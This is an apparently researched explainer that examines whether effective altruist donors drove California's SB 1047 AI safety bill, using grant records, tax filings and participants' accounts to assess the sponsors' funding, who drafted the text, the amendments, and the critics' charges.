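# Was support for California's AI safety bill SB 1047 driven by effective altruist funding?

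## The bill, its sponsors and the charge against them

Senate Bill 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

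Wiener accused the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" about the bill (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). Opponents said the bill came from a few advocacy groups that depended on money from effective altruist donors. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, and part of it prioritizes reducing the risk of human extinction, including from AI. The opponents' accusation contains several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

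### What the bill would have required

Most state AI bills at the time dealt with what AI systems produce, such as misinformation or discriminatory decisions. SB 1047 dealt mainly with how companies develop the systems, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed, and set out what a company must do before training a model and before releasing it.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) took on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Below that level, much of the responsibility for modified copies stayed with the original developer, which worried people who publish open models.

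The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which it defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the act would be a serious crime when committed by a person; and other harms of comparable severity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

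Under the bill, before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. Yearly outside audits would have begun in 2026. The state Attorney General could sue over violations. Penalties for those that caused harm or an imminent threat could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. The bill also protected whistleblowers and provided for a public computing cluster, CalCompute.

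Earlier versions were stricter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analysed one of them for a hearing on 2 April. It required developers to certify their safety findings, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show that in August the legislature replaced the certificate with an ordinary statement of compliance and dropped the division. Some of the sharpest attacks on the bill's backers came before those changes.

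The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 to 1, with seven members absent, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), which lists every name. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave the count as 49 to 15. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 to 9, according to both FastDemocracy's action history and the vote record of CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, which opposed the bill.

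Newsom's veto message focused on the bill's design. He objected that it imposed strict standards on large systems even for basic functions and did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, excerpts the message.

### What a sponsor does in Sacramento

In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside person or group behind it, and the legislator whose name is on it is called the author. In Congress, that legislator is called the sponsor. Micheli (2024), in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*, quotes the official glossary's definition of a sponsor as someone who "developed a piece of legislation and advocates its passage". He adds that the Office of Legislative Counsel, the legislature's own lawyers, drafts the formal version of every bill, even when the sponsor provides a full text.

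The work that sponsors do varies widely. A former lobbyist told KQED for its 2015 article *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself* that a sponsor sometimes drafts the legislation, writes the talking points and lobbies for the bill. A union official described a narrower role of working closely with the bill's author and campaigning publicly. A group that sponsored SB 1047 therefore did more than endorse it, but its sponsorship doesn't show who wrote the text.

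Outside sponsorship is also common. Kroeger's *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022) found that 40 percent of the bills introduced in California between 1993 and 2014 had an outside sponsor, as did more than 60 percent of those that became law. Sponsored bills passed more often than otherwise similar bills without sponsors. So outside sponsors probably helped SB 1047, as they have thousands of other bills.

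No rule obliges legislators to name them. KQED's reporters found a sponsor on only 15 percent of bills in 2013–14, against the 39 percent that an earlier newspaper investigation had counted for 2007–08, and Capitol staff told them that bad publicity had taught legislators to stop naming sponsors. Wiener did name his. The Judiciary Committee's analysis for the April hearing identified all three on its first page:

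- **The Center for AI Safety Action Fund** is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research charity that Dan Hendrycks leads. CAIS organised the 2023 open letter that warned of a "risk of extinction from AI".
- **Encode Justice** is a youth movement that campaigns for what it calls safe and equitable AI.
- **Economic Security California Action** is the state arm of Economic Security Project Action, a national advocacy group. Its director, Teri Olle, argued for SB 1047 in the language of corporate power, saying in Wiener's press release that it was time to "hold Big Tech accountable".

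### The donors

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) are the two funders that recur in the accusations. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. SFF recommends grants, largely on threats to human survival, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funds most of them.

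Critics tended to group all of this money together. "EA-linked money" can mean only money from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures, or it can also include money from donors such as Tallinn who fund the same field. A group could have taken money from these other donors without ever receiving any from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures.

### The charge

The charge had a precedent in Washington. In 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy's money, passing through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service, paid AI fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the network was drawing lawmakers' attention toward speculative dangers and away from present harms such as bias. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the funder had played no active role in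 choosing, training or placing the fellows. Spokespeople for two think tanks with large Open Philanthropy grants, RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, likewise said that funders had no control over their conclusions. The grants were easy to document, but on the question of control, readers had mostly the critics' suspicions and the denials of the organizations involved.

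By mid-July 2024, someone on social media had posted a list of EA-affiliated organisations that supported SB 1047, including some that Tallinn funded. Garry Tan, the chief executive of Y Combinator, replied, "EA just doing EA things." Goldman reported the exchange on 15 July.

That same month, Brandon Gorrell made the case at length in Pirate Wires, an online publication about technology and politics. He wrote that CAIS had taken about $10 million from Open Philanthropy and that its lobbying arm "in all but name" wrote the bill. Much of the article was about Gray Swan, a company Hendrycks had co-founded, which Gorrell thought might profit from the law. He also quoted Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, who described the group's role as technical advice and said Wiener's office made the final decisions.

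In August the policy writer Dean Ball made a broader attack in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, also for Pirate Wires. He called Open Philanthropy "EA's money arm" and repeated the claim that CAIS had effectively drafted the bill. He added that Wiener and the donors' circle already knew each other because Open Philanthropy had for years funded the movement for more housing construction, one of Wiener's main causes. According to Ball, legislators wanted to act on AI after ChatGPT appeared and turned to EA-funded groups because these "were the only ones who showed up". He also claimed that nearly everyone relevant outside the EA community opposed the bill.

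Brian Chau, who ran an advocacy group called Alliance for the Future, made the charge most harshly. In From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, written after the August amendments, he attacked the "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who were paying the salaries of CAIS. ("Doomer" is a mocking name for people who think that AI may destroy humanity.) In an article for the magazine Reason, which he excerpted in From the New World, he named the movement's backers as Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After the veto, Chau wrote in From the New World that CAIS had "written and co-sponsored" the bill, without the qualifier "in all but name" that Gorrell and Ball had used.

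### Three claims and how to test them

The charge consists of three claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. The first is that a sponsor took EA-linked money, the second is that this money produced the bill, and the third is that support from outside the funded network was negligible or faked.

A published grant or a tax filing that shows a payment to a sponsor confirms the claim that the sponsor took effective altruist money, in the narrow or the wide sense depending on the payer. However, a grant to a research charity is not a grant to its lobbying arm, and a payment from 2022 is very unlikely to have been made with a 2024 bill in mind. What holds for one sponsor also may not hold for the other two. The claim is harder to refute than to confirm, because American lobbying nonprofits don't have to publish their donors' names. If the funders' own databases show no payment, that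 is evidence against the claim but doesn't disprove it.

Even if the funding existed, it would not show that the donor directed the work. People who fear a catastrophe from AI give to organisations that already share that fear, and the staff of those organisations would have wanted a law like SB 1047 before any cheque arrived. We should expect donor and recipient to agree whether the donor gave orders or merely picked allies and left them alone, so their agreement cannot show which happened. The absence of written instructions cannot show this either, because US tax law penalises private foundations that earmark grants for lobbying, and a careful foundation would leave no such instructions whether or not it directed the work.

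The claim that the money *produced* the bill can be read in two ways. One is that donors or their staff asked for it. Evidence for that would be a grant made for work on the bill, correspondence about its text, or a funder's employee in the drafting sessions. Ball's remark about who showed up suggests a weaker reading, which I find more plausible, that nobody gave orders but the grants paid for the only experts who took part. The test of this reading is whether Wiener would have introduced a similar bill without those experts. The claim is much stronger if the Action Fund brought him the idea and the language and he had no other source for either. It is weaker if he had announced his plans before the group existed, drew on other advisers, or accepted changes that his sponsors disliked.

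The claim about wider support is the one whose meaning can shift most easily. In its strong form, it accuses the campaign of astroturfing, which means presenting a campaign as spontaneous public support while hiding who organises or pays for it. Ball came close to this when he wrote that EA-funded groups bore "nonpartisan and official-sounding names". Proving it would require evidence of concealment, such as endorsers who hid that they had taken the donors' money, or citizens' letters written by a paid firm. The sponsors were openly listed, which is evidence against concealment of who organised the campaign, but a committee analysis does not disclose who funds a sponsor.

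Testing the milder form, that hardly anyone else cared for the bill, requires examining who endorsed it, what they had to gain or lose, and how pollsters worded their questions. The opponents need the same scrutiny, since their campaign had wealthy backers too. But the number of outside supporters depends on who counts as an outsider. Ball spoke of parties outside the EA *community*, whose members are linked by belief and acquaintance, while the charge as a whole is about payment. If everyone who worries about catastrophic AI counts as part of the community, the bill had few supporters outside it almost by definition. Ball himself named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, among the academics who lent the cause credibility, and Chau noted after the veto that the screen actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, had supported the bill.

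## What grant records show about the sponsors' money

The two main funders publish their grants, so readers can mostly look up whether the sponsors took effective altruist money. Open Philanthropy kept a public database of its grants, and SFF lists most of the payments it recommends that Tallinn make. The recipients publish much less. A lobbying nonprofit's yearly tax return, Form 990, shows its income, spending and officers' pay, but not necessarily its donors. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from the funders, and gifts from donors who choose not to publish them are hard to trace.

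| Date | Recipient | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–Sept 2022 | CAIS | FTX | at least $6,500,000 | unknown |
| Nov 2022 | CAIS | Open Philanthropy | $5,160,000 | general support |
| Feb 2023 | CAIS | Open Philanthropy | $1,433,000 | philosophy fellowship, workshop, prizes |
| April 2023 | CAIS | Open Philanthropy | $4,025,729 | general support |
| Oct 2023 | CAIS | Open Philanthropy | $1,866,559 | exit grant |
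| 2024 | CAIS | Tallinn, through SFF's Initiative Committee | $1,000,000 | general support |
| 2024 | CAIS | Tallinn, through SFF's Initiative Committee | $300,000 | research on export controls |
| 2024 | Action Fund | Tallinn, through SFF's Initiative Committee | $1,000,000 | general support |
| Late 2024 | Action Fund | Tallinn, SFF-2024 round | $1,621,000, of which $1,120,000 early | general support |
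| Late 2024 | CAIS | Tallinn, SFF-2024 round | $1,146,000, of which $50,000 early | general support |
| Late 2024 | Encode Justice | Tallinn, SFF-2024 round | $50,000, of which $10,000 early | general support |

### The Center for AI Safety and its exit grant

The Open Philanthropy money went to CAIS, which was not itself the sponsor. The first grant, in November 2022, was for general support, which a recipient may spend as it sees fit. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* describes the group's work at that point as technical research and field-building, meaning training and recruiting researchers. For the April 2023 grant, Open Philanthropy changed the description to "research, field-building, and advocacy". Open Philanthropy evidently knew that some of its money would support advocacy, although neither description mentions a law or a state.

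According to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety*, the February 2023 grant paid for a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well models withstand deliberate attempts to fool them), prizes at a machine learning conference, and philosophers to study AI safety. These uses had little to do with politics. Including this grant, the four grants total $12,485,288, which is more than Gorrell's figure of about $10 million.

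The October 2023 grant is the most relevant to SB 1047. Open Philanthropy called it an "exit grant", a last payment that gives an organisation time to adjust when a funder leaves, and expected it to provide about one year of operational support. Wiener introduced the bill three or four months later. A funder that wanted a California law and saw CAIS as the way to get one would have had little reason to stop funding it just before the campaign began, so the timing is fairly good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not commission the bill.

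It is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Sponsors work on a text before a legislator introduces it, so Open Philanthropy may already have known of the plan. The funder also gave no reason for leaving. Its last grant, a year of support starting in October 2023, would have lasted until about October 2024, and Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Whatever Open Philanthropy thought of the bill, that grant could have covered the charity's rent and salaries through almost the whole campaign.

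It is unclear when CAIS received that money. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, compiled from tax filings, lists only the two large general-support grants from Good Ventures, both under 2023. It also shows that the charity's income came from varied sources by 2024. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $333,333 for safety research, although OpenAI was one of the companies the bill aimed to regulate. Georgetown University passed on $360,869 as part of a research grant. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $2,505,740 over two years, but it manages accounts for individual donors, whose names do not appear in the filings. Some of that sum may be Tallinn's money, so adding it to his published grants would risk counting the same dollars twice.

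CAIS also took money from FTX, the exchange Chau had in mind when he named Bankman-Fried among the movement's backers. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that the company's bankruptcy managers sought a subpoena in October 2023 and put the transfers at $6.5 million or more. The payments arrived between May and September 2022, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit filings, lists CAIS's revenue for all of 2022 as $6,660,060. That is far too little to include both the FTX transfers and Open Philanthropy's first grant, so CAIS must have recorded at least part of one of them in some other way. It is also uncertain whether CAIS kept the FTX money. But FTX went bankrupt more than a year before the bill existed, so it is unlikely to have been the force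 behind it.

### The Action Fund and Jaan Tallinn

The bill's actual sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was founded in July 2023, according to its first tax return, excerpted in Intellispect's *Center For Ai Safety Action Fund Inc*. By December it had raised $718,870 and spent $139,139, none of it on outside lobbyists.

Contributions to the Action Fund rose to $3,532,366 in 2024, according to the return that Siviq reproduces. The Action Fund spent $2,394,762 that year, including $501,237 on lobbying fees and $476,914 on legal fees. SB 1047 is the only bill it named in its description of the year's work, but it also worked on federal policy, so the spending total overstates what it spent on California.

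At least 60 percent of those contributions appear to have come from Tallinn, by two routes that differ in who made the first move.

One was the Initiative Committee of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where Tallinn and two advisers discuss possible grants and two to five anonymous voters approve or reject them. SFF says the committee acts on its own ideas and does not take applications. In 2024 it gave the Action Fund $1,000,000 and also made grants to a pollster and an artists' project. So it chose the Action Fund without a request, which is the closest thing in the grant lists to a funder taking the initiative. The committee can also fund specific projects that it proposes, but it labelled this grant general support. By contrast, it designated its $300,000 grant to CAIS for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the federal office that runs export controls.

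The other route was SFF's regular grant round, to which organisations apply. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes how twelve evaluators estimated the good each extra dollar would do at each applicant and revised their estimates as they talked. Tallinn then decided how far to defer to each evaluator, software used these inputs to calculate proposed amounts, and he could make final adjustments. The evaluators sat on three panels. Nearly all of the Action Fund's award came from the main panel, whose members included the blogger Scott Alexander and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the effective altruist careers charity 80,000 Hours. The Action Fund's $1,621,000 was the largest award on the published list. That award and the $1,146,000 for CAIS made up about a seventh of the total recommended in the round.

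SFF had already paid the Action Fund $1,120,000 before the evaluators finished, through what it calls Speculation Grants. Granted AI, a grant directory, describes these as quick awards that the later round funds retroactively. The $1,621,000 includes the $1,120,000, since SFF's $19.01 million total for the round includes $3.99 million already paid as Speculation Grants. That left $501,000 to come when SFF announced the results.

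Some of Tallinn's money was probably paying for the campaign before the veto, but the records don't show how much. SFF publishes no payment dates. Its round took place in the second half of 2024, so the $501,000 probably came after the veto. The early $1,120,000 may have come before it, and the Initiative Committee's $1 million could have come at any point in the year. The Action Fund's tax return shows that it began 2024 with $606,431 in cash. Assuming even spending, it had used about $1.8 million by the end of September and needed some $1.2 million in new money by then. Other donors could have supplied that, but Tallinn was by far the largest known giver that year.

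No direct grant from Open Philanthropy to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund has turned up. The most natural source would have been the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a separate body for political work. ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists Tuna as its president and Moskovitz as a director. Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* counts 29 grants in tax year 2024 and 38 in 2023. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists all 29 from 2024 and the 21 largest from 2023, and none went to any of the bill's three sponsors. The smallest of those 21 was $198,647, so a smaller grant to a sponsor in 2023 remains possible.

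This absence is somewhat informative because the same body did fund AI policy work elsewhere. In 2024 it gave $2,948,728 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group in Washington. The lists also support Ball's remark about housing. In 2023 the same body gave $2,977,361 to California YIMBY, which campaigns for more homebuilding. That grant fits his suggestion of a shared social circle, but it was not money for SB 1047.

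Indirect funding from Open Philanthropy, through CAIS, is harder to rule out. Hendrycks heads both CAIS and the Action Fund, yet the Action Fund reported no related organisations, so its general contributions could include a transfer from CAIS that isn't identified. It also received $98,798 in donated services and office space from a giver it did not name. If that giver was CAIS, Open Philanthropy's money may have helped pay for them.

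The Action Fund's return includes a schedule of large contributors, but the public copy replaces every name and amount with the word "RESTRICTED". The IRS did not receive the Action Fund's first return until 15 November 2024, nearly seven weeks after the veto, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*. An officer signed the return for 2024, the year of the bill, in November 2025. Gorrell, Ball and Chau therefore wrote about the sponsor's money when its own accounts were unavailable, which may help explain why they relied so heavily on the grants to CAIS.

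### Encode Justice

Encode Justice, now called Encode, got far less. SFF recommended $50,000 for it in the 2024 round, and only $10,000 of that was an early payment. The panel that included Alexander and Todd recommended nothing for it. The recommendation came from a smaller panel and from an average of all the evaluators' scores.

Encode's *Donate* page lists other backers but gives no amounts or dates. One is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and that Tallinn co-founded, so its money counts as EA-linked in the wide sense. Others, including the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Archewell Foundation of Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, have no obvious tie to effective altruism. Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at leading AI companies, but accepts donations from those companies' ordinary employees.

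OpenAI tried to get a fuller account through subpoenas in 2025, while it was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that in August a sheriff's deputy brought an OpenAI subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode itself.

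The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced the nine requests in *OpenAI #15*. He is not neutral, because he was an evaluator in SFF's 2024 round and received a $200,000 gift from Tallinn that year. One request was for documents identifying everyone who had ever given Encode money, with amounts and dates. Another was for all documents about SB 53, the AI transparency law that Newsom signed in September 2025.

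Encode gave OpenAI no documents. Calvin told Goldman that the group had formally replied that it would produce none because Musk did not fund it. This addressed OpenAI's suspicion about Musk but not its broader request for a list of donors. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that the company wanted to know whether the group was working with OpenAI's competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, accusing the groups the company had subpoenaed of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave". By October Kwon was saying that the period for gathering evidence had closed and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

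The episode therefore added no donor to the public list. It is also weak support for the charge about SB 1047, because OpenAI was mainly looking for links to Musk and Meta, rivals with a commercial motive, and was asking about a later bill. Encode's refusal doesn't suggest guilt either, since advocacy groups of all kinds resist giving donor lists to the companies they criticise.

### Economic Security Project Action

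The third sponsor looks different from the other two. ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Action Inc* lists contributions of $2,414,945 in 2023 and $4,389,893 in 2024 but names no donors. The group's chair, Chris Hughes, co-founded Facebook with Moskovitz and others, but that connection is not evidence that Moskovitz funded the group.

More is known about the funding of its sister charity, the Economic Security Project. Cause IQ lists $1,071,793 from the Hopewell Fund and $1,525,900 from Fidelity Charitable, which, like the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, passes on money for donors it does not name. InfluenceWatch's *Economic Security Project Action* connects the two sister organisations to the Hopewell Fund and the Sixteen Thirty Fund, which finance many American centre-left causes. Hewlett Foundation's *Economic Security Project* records that the foundation has also paid for the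 charity's work, including a campaign for free government tax filing.

The purposes of the grants support the same conclusion. Grantable's *Economic Security Project Inc* counts $30.9 million from 46 funders between 2020 and 2024, with the names hidden. The recent grants are overwhelmingly for cash payments to families, tax credits and childcare. One mentions AI, a $100,000 grant in 2024 for a meeting on "AI resources for the benefit of the US public". That sounds closer to CalCompute, the bill's public computing cluster, than to the risk of human extinction.

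A search for EA-linked money found neither the sponsor nor its sister charity in SFF's two lists for 2024 or in the Open Philanthropy Action Fund's grant lists. Because so many donors are unnamed, this cannot rule out a payment through an intermediary. But nobody making the charge has pointed to one, and the sponsor had its own reasons to want the bill, which concerned corporate power and public ownership.

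### What the sponsors took

The tallies below keep CAIS apart from the Action Fund. The wide figures include the narrow ones.

| Organisation | Narrow sense: Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures | Wide sense: also Tallinn, FTX and similar donors |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS Action Fund (sponsor) | none found | $2,621,000 |
| CAIS (its sister charity) | $12,485,288 | $14,931,288, or at least $21.4 million with FTX |
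| Encode Justice (sponsor) | none found | $50,000, plus an unknown sum from the Future of Life Institute |
| Economic Security Project Action (sponsor) | none found | none found |

In the wide sense, then, it is true that sponsors took effective altruist money, the Action Fund on a large scale and Encode Justice on a small one. In the narrow sense, there is no documented payment to any sponsor, only to CAIS, the charity that shares a president with the Action Fund. The Open Philanthropy millions that critics cited were real grants to CAIS, but the funder was already withdrawing its support. For 2024, critics should have focused on Tallinn.

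The largest gap is the $718,870 that the Action Fund raised in 2023, when it was hiring its first staff and before the bill was introduced. Nobody has publicly accounted for that money. At least $911,000 of the fund's 2024 income came either from donors other than Tallinn or from Tallinn through a route that SFF did not publish. A single large donation from Good Ventures in either year would change the narrow tally, and one from a donor with no interest in effective altruism would weaken the wider charge.

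Nearly all of these grants were for general support, so even a complete list of donors would not show whether a particular donation paid for meetings in Sacramento or work on the bill's text. It also would not show whether Tallinn ever discussed SB 1047 with Hendrycks, or whether the Action Fund would have sponsored the bill with half the budget.

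## Who started the bill, who wrote it and who stood to gain

The main evidence about whose idea SB 1047 was comes from the people involved, since grant records can't show this. Most of those people had reasons to slant their accounts. Wiener and the sponsors wanted the decisions to look like his, while opponents wanted to show that a lobby was behind the bill. The two sides still mostly agree about the early steps.

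### From the salons to the bill

Wiener told Piper (2024), a journalist at Vox, that the bill grew out of dinners and "salons" with AI engineers and startup founders in early 2023. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he said these people had asked him for the conversation. Some worked at AI companies, and they worried that the public was relying on the companies' non-binding promises. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* dates Wiener's first talks on AI safety to March 2023.

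At least one of the people who briefed Wiener came from effective altruist circles. Scott Alexander, who later sat on the SFF panel that recommended most of the Action Fund's largest award, tells the story on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Someone asked Alexander's former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, and she worked out her pitch on the car ride to the senator's office. A few months later she heard that he had taken it to heart. So people who feared AI did seek Wiener out, but the story is about acquaintances persuading a politician and mentions no grant.

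CAIS set up the Action Fund in July 2023. Calvin later said on a podcast, quoted by Pirate Wires, that it did so partly because it was "getting lots of inquiries from policymakers, including Senator Wiener". A charity can do only limited lobbying, so CAIS wanted a separate body for it. After Calvin contacted the Pirate Wires editors, they added a missing step to their account. In the corrected version, Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS created the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the fund to co-sponsor a bill. But according to the same correction, Calvin said the request to co-sponsor came before the fund existed. In both versions, Wiener approached CAIS. Ball, a critic of the bill, also wrote that Wiener "turned to Hendrycks and CAIS". Since a sponsor and an opponent agree on this, it is probably true, and it counts against the idea that donors used CAIS to bring Wiener a bill.

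On 13 September 2023 Wiener published SB 294, an "intent bill", or outline that legislators release for comment before writing the full text. It was less than three pages long, according to TIME, but already contained much of SB 1047. It proposed safety testing for the largest models, legal liability for careless developers, security against theft by foreign states, and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Government Technology reported that it also proposed giving oversight to a new or existing state agency. Wiener told TIME that he had not decided which agency, or how large a model had to be before the rules applied.

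The press release from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, named one group he had consulted, the Alignment Research Center, and quoted its founder, Paul Christiano. It also quoted a researcher at AI Impacts and an investor at Bloomberg Beta. It did not mention CAIS, though Wiener had evidently been in touch with CAIS by then. CAIS may therefore have helped with the outline, but it was not his only source of advice. However, the Alignment Research Center and AI Impacts study the same dangers as CAIS, so his expert advice leaned toward concern about those dangers.

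Wiener says he tried to correct for that. He told Frazier and colleagues that he texted the outline to venture capitalists and senior technology executives, including people he expected to dislike it, and received very little feedback. He also said that before introducing SB 1047 he sent a draft to several people who later opposed it, and that some of them called it reasonable. He declined to name them, so nobody can check this claim.

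If Wiener's account is right, it partly supports Ball's remark that EA-funded groups "were the only ones who showed up". Money mattered because a group with paid policy staff can answer a senator's request for help with a draft law. But venture capital firms could afford lawyers too. Wiener guessed that they stayed away because they were busy or expected the bill to fail.

### Who wrote the text

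Neither Pirate Wires article cited a draft, an email or a witness showing that CAIS wrote the bill "in all but name". Gorrell relied on Calvin's statement that Wiener wanted help "fleshing that out", and on how thoroughly Hendrycks defended the provisions in public. Other writers also credit the sponsors with a large role in writing it. Goldman (2024) wrote in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks had played "a big role in drafting" the bill. Alexander, who supported the bill, wrote that it owed "much of its specifics" to its three sponsors. The Action Fund probably supplied much of the technical language.

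That is compatible with Calvin's statement that Wiener's office made the final decisions, since a legislator can adopt someone else's wording and still decide what stays. A better test is whether the text followed CAIS's preferences.

Alexander, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits the idea for CalCompute to Economic Security and supposes that someone made a deal to combine its wish list with that of the AI safety groups. Economic Security's director centred her statement on CalCompute in the announcement from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. But CalCompute was already in the 2023 outline, and Wiener's office said then that it built on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. Either Economic Security was advising Wiener before September 2023, or it took up an idea he already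 had. In both cases, the idea would not have come from CAIS. CalCompute would also help more researchers and startups build large models, which is an odd aim for a bill described as "doomer".

Ball also wrote that CAIS had called for stringent rules on models trained with more than 10^23 operations. If so, the bill's threshold of 10^26 was a thousand times higher than CAIS wanted, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that CAIS drafted the bill. Wiener also told Piper that he had rejected two stronger measures, a licence for developers and strict liability, which would have made them pay for harm even if they had been careful.

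Wiener would probably have introduced some AI safety bill in 2024 even without the Action Fund, though the bill's definitions and thresholds might well have been different. He had discussed the subject for months before the fund existed, and he had other advisers who shared the fund's concerns.

### What the amendments show about control

Once the bill was public, many other people changed it. Open-source developers, who release models for anyone to copy and modify, feared that the bill would require them to be able to shut down copies they no longer controlled. Wiener told Piper that he amended the bill to rule this out. He also shifted responsibility away from a model's original developer once somebody else had changed the model enough.

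In June the Assembly's privacy committee, led by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, rewrote large parts of the bill, and its analysis lists the changes. Until then, the bill would have let a developer exempt a model from most of its requirements by certifying in advance that the model would have no dangerous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that nobody could know this before training the model. The committee's staff agreed that the rule was confusing, and the committee removed the exemption, which made the bill stricter. The committee also put the planned Frontier Model Division under a five-member board and let the division adjust the computing thresholds from 2027.

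In August the legislature dropped the division after the AI company Anthropic sent a letter asking for changes to the bill. Calvin said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* that Wiener's office and the sponsors worked with committee staff to adopt "a good fraction" of those changes, some in modified form. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care", the standard that ordinary negligence law already applies to companies, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The legislature also removed rules on the prices that cloud companies and developers could charge.

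Wiener told The Nation (2024) that his team liked the "bulk" of Anthropic's proposals, but he was reluctant to give up the ability to enforce the bill before any harm had occurred.

These changes show that CAIS did not control the final text, since a committee chair and a company that the bill would have regulated both won major revisions. They are weaker evidence about the first draft, and they don't show that Wiener overruled his sponsors. Calvin described the August changes without complaint, and sponsors often give up parts of a bill to get the rest passed.

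### The housing grants

Wiener has championed the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") housing movement since at least 2018. According to Ball, Open Philanthropy had given around $5 million to YIMBY efforts by late 2023. He wrote that $500,000 of this had gone to California YIMBY by the time the group sponsored SB 10, a Wiener housing bill that became law in 2021.

The link is real, and Ball's total may be too low, since Open Philanthropy's political arm gave California YIMBY almost $3 million in 2023 alone. But the money went to a housing group, and Ball cites no payment to Wiener. At most, the grants show that the funder and Wiener had allies in common and that Wiener had reason to think well of the funder. They don't explain why he would adopt its views on a different subject.

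Piper wrote that Wiener's record on housing and public safety had made him one of the technology industry's favourite legislators. If old friendships from housing had decided his position on AI, they should also have drawn him toward the investors and founders who fought the bill. He said on *Scaling Laws* that he lost some of his supporters over the bill.

### Gray Swan

The most specific accusation of private gain concerned Hendrycks. His AI security company, Gray Swan, launched publicly on 16 July 2024, while the bill was before the Assembly. Its first products were Shade, a tool for testing AI models, and Cygnet, a language model designed to resist misuse. It already had a contract with the British government worth about £129,000, according to Pirate Wires.

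At that point, the bill required developers to assess their models for dangerous capabilities and, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from an outside auditor. Gorrell argued that a man who had helped write these rules could now make money from them. He wrote that even if Gray Swan never acted as an auditor, auditors would need data that a tool like Shade could collect. He added that the company might also gain power if its tests became the accepted standard.

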